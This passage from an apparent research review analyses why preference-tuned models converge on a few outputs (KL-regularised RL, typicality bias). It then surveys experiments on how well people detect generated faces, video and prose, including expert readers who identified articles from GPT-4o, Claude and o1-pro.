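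π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y / β)

For answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters. Suppose the reference writes a lighthouse story 60% of the time and an equally good bakery story 40% of the time, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The power is then 6, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and the split becomes 92 to 8. A temperature of 1/6 would have the same effect, but here the sharpening is part of the model, and a user's temperature setting would act on top of it.

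A very slight preference produces this result. With these numbers, the lighthouse story's reward is only 0.2 higher, so labellers would choose it about 55% of the time. Raising the exact odds, 1.225, to the tenth power gives about 7.6, and multiplying by the reference's own odds of 1.5 gives 11.4 again. Typicality bias is thus a case of the majority effect in which the majority agrees with the reference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the data rather than the algorithm, and say that it would occur even with a perfect reward model and perfect training. But the amount of narrowing depends on both the data and the algorithm. At β = 1, the same bias would turn 60/40 into only 65/35.

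Jokes are a natural place to look for the effect, since many are about equally good. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model was asked five times for a joke about cars. It told the same one each time, about a car that got a flat tyre from a fork in the road.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. Since the two base models come from different companies and gave similar results, the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them.

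The evidence that α is positive in these data seems strong. Its meaning is less clear, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If clearer answers are also more typical, some of the measured bias is a sensible preference for clarity. And because the ratings were for helpfulness, they may be a poor guide to how people choose between stories.

The size of the sharpening is even more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are equal for a one-token answer, but for a 200-token answer the average is the total divided by 200, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to less than 0.003 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the power would then be about 1.03 instead of 6.7. Taken literally, the estimate predicts strong sharpening for very short answers and almost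 none for long ones, unless β is much smaller.

Raising the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 exaggerates the differences between them but keeps their order, so among equally good stories, typicality bias can only promote those that were already more probable under the reference model. If the story an assistant tells most often were rare in its reference model, the cause would have to be something else, such as a feature that labellers liked for reasons other than typicality.

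### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the training objective itself specifies a narrow distribution. Even a model that optimized it perfectly, with unlimited computing, would collapse, although developers often treat the loss of variety as a side effect that more exploration or more careful training can cure.

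Their argument uses the ratio formula above. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward answer is about 10⁴³ times as likely. Reward-model scores are almost never exactly equal, so in practice one answer or a small group of near-identical answers would get nearly all the probability.

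Exactly equal rewards cause a different problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, every correct answer typically gets 1 and every wrong answer 0. The relative probability of two correct answers then stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes one proof 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. This training makes wrong answers less likely, but it cannot make an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

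When an unusual answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which is more likely after tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues built a toy example with two good regions. The region with the higher probability under the reference model had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the preference did switch from the first region to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. At most values of β, one region is much more likely than the other. With hundreds of good answers, each with its own reward and reference probability, no single β could make them all equally likely, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards.

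### Possible answers and likely ones

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) report a result that seems to contradict all this. They train one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, and add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both objectives. The optimum of such an objective gives every possible action a nonzero probability, and they conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

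The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so any answer that the reference model can produce remains possible, but it can become extremely rare. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, the reference model produces both equally often, and β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the minority's answer about once in a million outputs. Someone who requested a new story every minute would wait about two years on average to see it.

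In the 60% example, the penalty does little to preserve the rarer answer. Suppose B's reward is 0 and A's is 0.41, with β = 0.1 as before. A model that keeps the reference's even split scores 0.203 on the full objective. The optimum, with 98.3% A, scores 0.338, and a model that has dropped B scores 0.336. That last model's KL divergence from the even reference is log 2, about 0.69, so the penalty for dropping half of the reference's output is only 0.07 points of reward. The score rises steeply when B's probability first increases from zero, so the optimum always includes some B, but B's entire 1.7% share adds less than 0.002 points.

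The disagreement is therefore mostly about what collapse means. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution varied only if *all* the high-reward answers have high probability. Juneja and colleagues require only that no action disappears. The stricter definition is the relevant one for a reader who sees only ten stories.

### Before training reaches the optimum

These percentages describe the end point of training, which real models may never reach, so the 98% is best read as showing the direction in which training pushes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. β is also not always constant. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target distance and used a controller to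 raise β when the model moved too far and lower it when the model stayed too close.

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the push toward a single answer had only a small effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on real users' requests with a standard algorithm and a reward model. The average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Variety in wording rose, and the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed.

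Training can also narrow output more than the optimum requires. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the form of KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises, which lets a model concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions and neglect others. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, this form of divergence has that effect when the model is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. A flexible model can match both humps, and they consider large networks flexible enough. The two explanations are compatible, since the target could be narrow and the model could still cover only part of it.

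Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the steps of training itself. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and climbs the average score by plain gradient ascent. An outcome's advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average. They prove that for any two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

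The probabilities on the right-hand side cause the narrowing, because an outcome that is already common gets a larger push. Suppose a model writes a good lighthouse story 40% of the time, an equally good bakery story 20% of the time and a failed story 40% of the time. Good stories score 1 and failed ones 0. The average is 0.6, so both good stories have an advantage of 0.4. The push is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the lighthouse story and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the bakery story. The lighthouse story becomes more common relative to the bakery story even though they score the same, and its larger share increases its next push.

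Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable and say that the lead grows exponentially, but their formula supports a weaker claim. As the failed stories disappear, the average approaches 1 and the advantages shrink, so the lighthouse's lead keeps growing but ever more slowly. If every outcome had the same reward from the start, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. They also state that the formula holds with a KL penalty as long as the objective remains the average score, but adding the penalty changes the objective. At the penalised optimum, the lighthouse and the bakery return to the reference's ratio of 2 to 1. The feedback loop therefore describes training without a penalty, or training with a weak penalty before it reaches the optimum.

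Two small experiments suggest that the loop matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an entropy bonus to train a model on a grid with four equally good regions. Most of the probability ended up in a single region, although the objective treats all four alike. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the model covered all four.

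In the other experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small language model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. According to their analysis, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet across several values of β, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was already more likely under the reference model. A run that settled on 2 would have moved away from both the reference and the optimum, so the target distribution alone cannot explain that result.

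## Experiments with viewers of generated faces and video

Mode collapse is visible only across many outputs, but people also complain about single faces and clips. In most experiments on such complaints, viewers see real and generated work mixed together and guess which is which. In recent experiments with video, viewers were right roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Results for still faces vary more, from well below chance to about two thirds correct. Hardly any of these experiments measured whether the work felt eerie, so most of the evidence is about detection and only indirectly about unease.

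### Sensitivity and bias

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips of nature, history or film scenes. Half the clips were real, though nobody told the viewers the proportion. None of the viewers worked with AI, graphics or video. They could replay each clip as often as they liked before answering "real" or "AI-generated".

Viewers correctly judged whether a clip was real or generated 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips, in which a model animates a still picture, as generated. They recognised only 49% of the outpainted clips, in which a model extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and 43% of the text-to-video clips, which a model makes from a written description alone. They accepted 64% of the real clips as real, but only 48% of the real nature scenes.

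These percentages mix skill with willingness to answer "AI". Someone who gave that answer every time would catch all the generated clips without any skill. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of artificiality, that these impressions form one bell curve for real clips and another for generated ones, and that the viewer answers "AI" above some threshold. If H is the share of generated clips that viewers call AI and F is the share of real clips that they call AI, then

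d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and zero means guesswork. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c is a lean towards answering "real".

Each technique supplied six clips, so the hit rate, H, is the unweighted average of 79%, 49% and 43%, which is 57%. The false-alarm rate, F, is 36%. These rates give a sensitivity, d′, of 0.176 + 0.358, or about 0.53, and a response bias, c, of about +0.09. Two bell curves 0.53 standard deviations apart share almost 80% of their area.

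The averages in Sarfraz and colleagues' study don't support the general bias they report towards assuming that clips are synthetic. Viewers answered "AI" about 46% of the time, although half the clips were generated, and the criterion c is slightly on the side of "real". Unbiased viewers with the same sensitivity would have called 39% of the real clips AI, slightly more than the 36% that these viewers did. The claim does fit the nature scenes, where viewers called 52% of the real footage AI. They called 61% of the outpainted nature clips AI, only nine percentage points more, so the 61% is weak evidence that they could tell the two apart.

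The 43% score for text-to-video, by contrast, understates viewers' sensitivity. It is lower than guessing would give, but viewers called real clips AI even less often, so they could also distinguish these clips slightly from real ones.

Two larger studies give similar or somewhat better results. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, had 973 American adults each watch 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as someone making avocado toast. The generated clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of nearly 18,000 real and generated videos. They could consult a sheet of 16 still frames and could answer "uncertain", which the table counts as not answering "generated".

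| Study | Generated clips called generated | Real clips called generated | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, all clips | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | +0.09 |
| – image-to-video | 79% | 36% | 1.16 | |
| – outpainting | 49% | 36% | 0.33 | |
| – text-to-video | 43% | 36% | 0.18 | |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 0.66 | +0.02 |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60% | 23% | 1.01 | +0.24 |

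None of the three experiments shows an overall lean towards answering "AI". Their sensitivities are harder to compare because the researchers chose their clips differently. In the Sarfraz experiment, five designers made several versions of each clip and kept the best. The three techniques also relied on different models, with Veo 3 making the text-to-video clips, so the low score for text-to-video may reflect Veo 3 more than the technique. Each combination of technique and theme had only two clips. With 87 viewers, the researchers could measure reactions to those two clips quite precisely, but not reactions to outpainted historical footage in general, for example.

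Xue and colleagues also ran the most direct test of unease. In a pilot, 100 people rated clips for eeriness on a seven-point scale. Among the clips the researchers kept for the main experiment, generated ones averaged 3.26 and real ones 3.07, which was not a significant difference. This is weak evidence that most viewers do not find well-made short generated clips creepy. The margin of error was more than 0.8 points either way, so the pilot could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had already discarded clips that looked artificial overall and refined their prompts when the motion was implausible. The scale also included word pairs such as "synthetic–real", so it partly measured whether viewers could tell that a clip was generated.

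### Where viewers look

In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips without human faces. Half the clips were real and half were generated by Veo 3.1. Viewers first had only to describe what happened, and then had to say whether each clip was generated.

In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while one stick on the device beside it turns into two. People who were simply watching looked mostly at the burst and then at the remains on the table, while people looking for signs of AI paid more attention to the device. Viewers who call a video free of mistakes may therefore have missed a plain error because they were following the action.

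Viewers were right 66% of the time in the detection task. The paper is inconsistent about whether they more often mistook generated clips for real ones or real clips for generated ones, but either way the bias is small and d′ is about 0.85.

Eye movements hardly differed between real and generated clips, but viewers who mistook a generated clip for a real one had looked at more separate points than those who recognised it as generated. Shi and colleagues conclude that gaze depends more on whether viewers think a video is real than on whether it is. The evidence is weak, because only one of the five measures, the number of points, differed significantly with belief. Where viewers looked may also have determined what they believed, rather than the reverse. In one clip, a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown, and the people who took the clip for real had mostly been looking elsewhere.

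In the group's next experiment, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues had 40 people watch each clip twice before answering. These viewers were right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for similar clips of physics demonstrations in the earlier study. The second viewing may have helped, though the two groups were different people. Unlike in the earlier study, gaze differed depending on whether a clip was real or generated. During the second viewing of generated clips, viewers' eyes made 17% shorter jumps and tended to return to places they had visited the first time. But because viewers were usually right, what they believed about a clip mostly matched its true origin, so the experiment can't easily separate the effects of the two.

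Another 50 people then rated the realism of 300 clips from Sora 2, Kling 3.0, Runway Gen-4.5, Pika 2.2 and Adobe Firefly. A statistical model that used only viewers' eye movements correctly predicted whether a clip's average rating was above the middle of the five-point scale for 71% of clips. Always guessing the more common answer would have been correct for 55%, and a model that used software measures of visual quality and motion was correct for 60%. The most useful predictor was how closely a viewer's eye movements on a second look at a clip matched those on the first, and clips with closer matches seemed less real.

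Shi and colleagues suggest that a real scene stays worth exploring, while a generated one has less to come back to. If so, viewers could plausibly sense this difference without seeing an error. But a viewer who notices an impossible detail the first time would also look at it again, so ordinary mistakes could produce the same pattern. The relationship was also weak for individual viewers (correlations of 0.22 or less), and predictions became useful only after averaging over eight or nine people per clip. Since the viewers rated realism, the result doesn't show that a clip with less to explore is less pleasant to watch.

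### Faces that seem more real than photographs

Viewers do worse than chance at telling some generated still faces from photographs. For *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 156 adults at the University of Florida and analysed the ratings of 147. Each person lay in a brain scanner and saw 40 photographs of real people and 40 generated faces for three seconds each, then rated them from 0 (certainly fake) to 10 (certainly real). Adults aged 18 to 37 rated the generated faces 0.25 points higher than the photographs, and adults aged 60 to 89 rated them 1.11 points higher.

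Both age groups rated the photographs about 5.2 on average, close to complete uncertainty. Younger adults rated the generated faces 5.4 on average, and older adults rated them 6.3. The older adults were therefore more convinced by the generated faces, but no more suspicious of the real ones. Among younger adults, the difference between the two ratings was statistically reliable but small.

The scans showed that the anterior insula, which responds to untrustworthy faces among other things, was less active when people looked at generated faces. The researchers interpreted this as a muted warning signal. They also suggest that current AI faces do not create uncanny feelings, and Nautilus' *What Goes on in Our Brains When We See an AI Face* (2026) adds that such faces may have passed the uncanny valley, the dip in Mori's curve. But participants in this task rated only how real the faces seemed,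 and a face can seem real and still be unpleasant. Activity in a region with several functions also cannot show that a viewer felt at ease.

The proposed cause is averageness. Psychologists often picture faces as points in a space whose dimensions are features such as the width of the nose. Most real faces lie fairly near the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. Common features appear most often in a generator's training data, and the generator may reproduce them even more often than they occur there, which would put its faces closer to the centre. People find such faces familiar and easy to process, and may mistake that ease for a sign that the face belongs to a real person. Typicality bias relies on the same psychology, but it affects judgments of what is good rather than what is real.

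Washburn and colleagues did not measure how average the faces were. They used StyleGAN2, a face generator trained to produce images that a second network would mistake for photographs. This training did not use human preferences, so if the faces are unusually average, preference tuning is not the reason. The way the researchers selected pictures may be part of the reason, though. They set StyleGAN2 to produce its full variety of faces, which also produces more flawed ones, and then picked out good faces by hand. They chose the photographs at random. Discarding odd-looking faces could by itself make the set more average, and more convincing, than the generator's normal output.

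A different kind of generator gave the opposite result. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 with photographs of real faces and images from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Viewers saw each face for under three seconds and were right 65% of the time, with a d′ of 0.85. They also judged that the real faces would stand out slightly less in a crowd. The generator may explain the difference from the Florida study, but so might the labelled examples that Ivory's viewers studied first, or the wider ethnic mix of the faces. An earlier reanalysis that Washburn and colleagues cite had found the "more real than real" effect for white faces only.

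Ivory and colleagues doubt that averageness explains the effect even where the effect occurs, citing newer work in which averageness did not reliably predict how real a synthetic face seemed. Evidence on memory also fits the theory poorly, because average faces should be easy to forget. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, participants remembered the generated faces better than the real ones. They also rated the generated faces as more attractive, yet could still tell the two kinds apart at better than chance.

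The brain may register differences that people cannot report. *Neural Signatures of Real and AI-Generated Face Perception* reports that electrical recordings from the scalp distinguish real from artificial faces about 150 milliseconds after they appear, even when viewers' own answers are near chance. This result may not explain the feeling that something is off, because a program that classifies brain recordings can use any systematic difference between the pictures, even a trivial one. In one set of StyleGAN3 faces, for example, the real photographs had slightly stronger colours.

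### Exceptional and trained viewers

That set comes from *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which compared super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, with ordinary viewers. Ordinary viewers caught about 30% of the StyleGAN3 faces and super-recognisers caught 41%. The super-recognisers' d′ was almost exactly zero, which is chance performance, and the ordinary viewers' was about −0.5, which is worse than chance.

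Viewers who saw no difference between real and generated faces would have an average d′ of zero. The negative d′ means that these viewers were responding to a difference but took it as a sign of a real person. When they saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the fake, ordinary viewers chose correctly only 42% of the time, so a general habit of answering "real" cannot explain the errors.

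Five minutes of training helped viewers detect generated faces. The researchers pointed out errors such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the face strangely, and gave feedback on ten practice faces. In new groups with this training, super-recognisers caught 64% of the generated faces and ordinary viewers caught 51%. The training brought ordinary viewers only up to chance, since they also mistook about half of the real faces for generated ones. It also taught people to look for artifacts, so it would help little with faces that have none.

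The super-recognisers' advantage was about as large with training as without it. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers rely on something other than artifacts, since otherwise the training should have helped ordinary viewers more. Dunn, White and colleagues propose in *Too good to be true* that the cue is averageness. In their experiment, 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated ordinary viewers by 7%. UNSW's statement about the research, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), describes the advantage as modest and notes that some ordinary viewers outperformed some super-recognisers. It adds that something other than flaws gives away the most advanced faces.

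If Dunn and colleagues are right, most viewers take a very average generated face for real because it seems familiar, while people with a finer sense of how faces vary find its lack of quirks suspicious. That would fit with a minority complaining about faces that the majority accepts. This is an inference, because the experiments measured whether people could identify generated faces, and a super-recogniser might do so without feeling any discomfort.

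### Sound

Most of the video experiments left out sound. Xue and colleagues did so because Midjourney's clips had none, and those from the other generators often had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. Removing sound made the comparison cleaner but also removed a likely cause of unease, so silent tests probably overstate how convincing such clips are in ordinary viewing.

In *Omni-Judge* (2026), participants rated videos from Sora 2 and Veo 3 with the sound on. They gave picture quality 4.32 for Sora 2 and 4.49 for Veo 3, but synchronisation between sound and motion only 3.41 and 3.60. One Sora 2 clip had speech without matching lip movements, and one Veo 3 clip had keyboard sounds although the hands were not typing.

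Cloned voices are convincing on their own. Ivory and colleagues also played people real voices and clones from the company ElevenLabs, and listeners correctly judged whether a voice was real only 54% of the time. People who were good with faces were not reliably good with voices. These systems therefore seem to be weaker at matching the timing of a voice to a face than at producing the voice itself.

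Out-of-sync sound can make people like a video less without making them more likely to think it has been digitally altered. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), researchers put a video's sound out of step with its picture, and the average liking score fell from 4.23 to 3.83. But some viewers of every version, including the unaltered one, said the video had been digitally altered, and the researchers found no substantial difference overall between the answers for the altered and unaltered versions. This is close to what people mean when they say that something feels off but can't say why. The cause here, however, was a technical fault, so the result doesn't show that a perfectly synchronised video would have the same effect.

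### The complaints about Chinese short dramas

观察者网 discusses complaints about flawless but unsettling actors, which were trending in China in July 2026. Experiments at the time were finding generated faces convincing. Differences in motion, repetition or selection could explain why experiments have not found the same reaction.

The commentary names facial movement as the cause, since it is slightly uneven in real people. Earlier work that the University of Florida (2026) describes gives this explanation some support, as viewers did no better than chance on still faces but were right about two thirds of the time on videos. The high recognition rate for image-to-video clips is also consistent with it, because these clips start from a given picture and the model has to generate the movement.

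But people also recognised 65% of Firefly's still faces as generated, so motion is not always necessary, and none of these experiments showed viewers the same generated person both still and moving. The eye-tracking studies did not use human faces. The commentary mentions a further difficulty, that heavily smoothed selfies and influencers' overfilled faces unsettled people in the same way before generated actors existed. Some generated videos already include breathing, random blinks and small muscle twitches. If motion is the main cause, people should complain less often about those videos, which researchers could check.

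Repetition might matter more in a drama than in a laboratory. An experimental clip lasts five or ten seconds, and researchers avoid showing similar ones. Xue and colleagues never gave anyone the same topic twice. Followers of short dramas see the same kind of face for hours, and 观察者网 warns that producers who adjust faces to audience reactions will push them all towards a single ideal. An average, attractive face could be pleasant once and unpleasant the twentieth time, much as the second left in the Kafka continuations was harmless until it kept coming back. None of these experiments tested this. But the Florida participants saw 40 generated faces in about twelve minutes, and the researchers have archived the ratings, so it may be possible to check whether the faces became less convincing during the session.

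Selection alone could explain the disagreement. According to 观察者网, tens of millions of people watch short dramas every day. If one in a hundred found the faces repulsive, that would be at least 100,000 people, easily enough for a trending topic. The eeriness pilot, with 100 participants, would have included about one such person, whose ratings would barely have changed the average. Experimenters also select their material, discarding poor clips that a drama producer in a hurry might keep.

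Viewers' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the main experiment by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of viewers expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Luck exaggerates the gap in scores, since chance alone would spread scores on 18 clips by about 11 percentage points and the actual spread was 14. Still, expectations varied far less than results.

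Selection seems the safest explanation because it requires only that a small minority react strongly, but it doesn't explain what they react to. A random sample would include few of these viewers, so researchers would do better to recruit people who already dislike these dramas, along with some who enjoy them. They could show both groups the same generated actor as a still photograph, in motion, with sound, and then again after twenty episodes.

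## Experiments with readers of generated prose

Most of the experiments with faces and video recruited ordinary viewers, but the most informative experiment on prose relied on unusually good readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five people whose majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles. Four less experienced readers did little better than chance on 60 of the same articles. The articles must therefore have contained signs of their origin that not everyone could recognize.

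### Five readers and 300 articles

Half the articles were non-fiction pieces from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each one from only its title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. The articles averaged about 730 words. Readers saw them in random order and without titles, so they could not match the pairs. They highlighted telling passages, decided whether a person or a machine had written the article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained the decision in a paragraph. They earned $2 an article, or roughly $15 to $30 an hour. The researchers wanted to know what *looked* machine-made, so they told readers that the task had no "correct" answer. Readers never learned which articles they had got wrong.

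The researchers first hired five people through Upwork, a freelancing site. Four of them, who did not use language models for writing, called 57% of the generated articles machine-made, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited generated text every day, misjudged two of 60 articles.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They tested ten editors and writers who often used language models on five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those then judged at least 90% of the full batch correctly. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts". Six of the ten frequent users did not qualify, so the paper's title overstates the result, although a test of such hard articles may have excluded some good readers.

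On the first batch, the experts correctly identified 93% of the generated articles and mislabeled 3% of the human ones as generated, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. The inexperienced readers' d′ was about 0.1, and viewers in the video experiments scored between 0.5 and 1.0. The experts' figure is biased upward because the researchers had chosen them partly for their scores on this batch. The other four batches are a fairer test because they contained only new articles.

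| Generated articles | Caught by the average expert | Human articles wrongly accused | Errors by majority vote, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, "humanized" | 74% | 7% | 0 |

For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o rewrote its own articles one sentence at a time. For the humanized batch, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that a reader with the guidebook would not recognize as generated. They settled on a prompt only once its articles could fool the paper's first author. The experts were less sure about this batch, giving 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating, but the vote was still right on every article.

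Most of the drop in the last two rows comes from one expert, who caught 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. The other four caught an average of 95% and 93%.

Voting also makes the group more accurate than its members, who were individually right about 91% of the time. If five such readers made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be wrong about two of 300 articles, close to the one error observed. So the experts' errors seem to have been nearly independent, which makes sense if they were noticing different things.

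### The reasons readers gave

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' explanations into categories, and one explanation could belong to several. The table shows how often the main categories came up, counting explanations for both correct and incorrect verdicts. "Surface" means a feature that a program could count fairly easily, and "judgement" means that the reader needed some idea of how a good writer would have handled the passage.

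| Reason | Share of explanations | Kind | Example in a generated article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Surface | "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence patterns | 36% | Surface | "it's not just this, it's this" |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Surface | No mistakes at all |
| Originality | 24% | Judgement | Penguins that "stand on their own flippers" |
| Quotations | 22% | Judgement | "every expert speaks the same way" |
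| Conclusions | 13% | Some of each | An ending with "a beacon of hope and inspiration" |
| Formality | 12% | Surface | "fundamentally alter the ability of accredited zoos" |
| Names and titles | 12% | Surface | Dr. Sarah Thompson and Dr. Emily Carter |

Hardly any of these are errors. Only 7% of explanations mentioned facts, and readers who discussed grammar tended to treat *correct* grammar as suspicious, since human writers make small mistakes.

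The name Emily or Sarah appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones, but only one expert noticed, remarking that Dr. Carter "by now has more than a lifetime's worth of qualifications". A scientist called Emily Carter is plausible in any one article, just as the second left is in any one continuation of Kafka's story. But someone who has read hundreds of outputs can find the name suspicious because they remember the other articles, and can therefore recognise a product of mode collapse from a single output.

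The surface cues are also the easiest to hide. When readers correctly identified o1-pro articles, 57% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. For the humanized articles, whose prompt had banned words typical of generated text, the figure was only 42%. The only article that fooled a majority of the experts was an o1-pro article about a telescope that might find a ninth planet. The three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure did not find enough evidence in those features to identify it as generated.

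### Cues that misled

The expert who missed the humanized articles had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" as proof of a human author, which worked until o1-pro started using them. Another expert knew the words ChatGPT overuses but had never used Claude. On the Claude batch, this expert caught 80% of the generated articles but also labeled 30% of the human ones as generated. When experts mistook human articles for generated ones, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because a journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

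The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI, expected people to write more correct sentences than machines, and attributed neutral prose to a machine. Other work finds similar mistakes. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which people wrongly took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that readers treat fluency and good grammar as evidence sometimes of a human author and sometimes of a machine.

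Different communities can also teach their members opposite cues for recognizing AI text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, examined 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors placed on pages they believed contained AI text, and surveyed students in Vermont about what makes writing seem generated. Students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, and editors with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Each group was flagging whatever seemed out of place in its own setting, since people expect neutrality in an encyclopedia but not in a student's message.

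This is the closest parallel in prose to the perceptual mismatch explanation of eeriness. A well-formed sentence can still be wrong for its context, and a reader might sense that without being able to point to a mistake. But Morgenstern and colleagues did not check who had written the tagged pages, so the results are not evidence that the suspicions were correct. They are good evidence of what makes people suspicious, though three editors placed about 70% of the tags.

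### Learning by exposure

Of the four inexperienced readers in the Russell experiment, one was a writer, one was a copywriter and tutor, and one did transcription and editing. The fourth used chatbots daily, though not for writing. Neither skill with language nor frequent use of AI seems to be enough by itself to recognize generated text, although four people are too few to be sure. The experiment also can't rule out that the experts were unusually observant to begin with.

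A randomised experiment gives better evidence that people can learn to recognise generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told after each pair whether they had correctly identified the generated passage.

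Readers who got feedback picked the human passage 65% of the time, compared with 55% for readers who got none. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each additional pair, more than doubling over the session, while the readers without feedback did not improve. Nobody explained any cues, so the readers who improved must have found them on their own.

Readers without feedback did worst when they were most confident, scoring below chance at the highest confidence level. A few were consistently wrong, like the ordinary viewers of StyleGAN3 faces, who responded to a real difference but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Readers may have erred partly because they believed human writing is easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the reader found the human passage more readable; with feedback, they were about three times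 as high. Washburn and colleagues suspect that viewers make a similar mistake with faces.

Participants' accuracy did not depend on how often they used AI, which counts against the idea that exposure is what matters. But the question about AI use covered every kind of use, and someone who asks a chatbot for facts or computer code may learn little about how it continues a Czech novel.

Reading more does not seem to help much either. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time, with a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2%. To improve, readers may need to know where each text came from. People who write with ChatGPT know this because they asked for the text, so every draft they edit is a labelled example, whereas people who read generated articles online without realising it see only unlabelled ones.

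These results fit poorly with an innate uncanny response. An instinct of the kind Mori proposed should not require months of editing chatbot drafts, so the inexperienced readers should have felt it too, yet they were confident and their accuracy was close to chance. The experts' comments on originality also describe boredom more than alarm. However, none of these experiments tested whether readers found the text eerie, and people who learn to recognise the style might well start to find it unpleasant.

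### Studies in which readers fail

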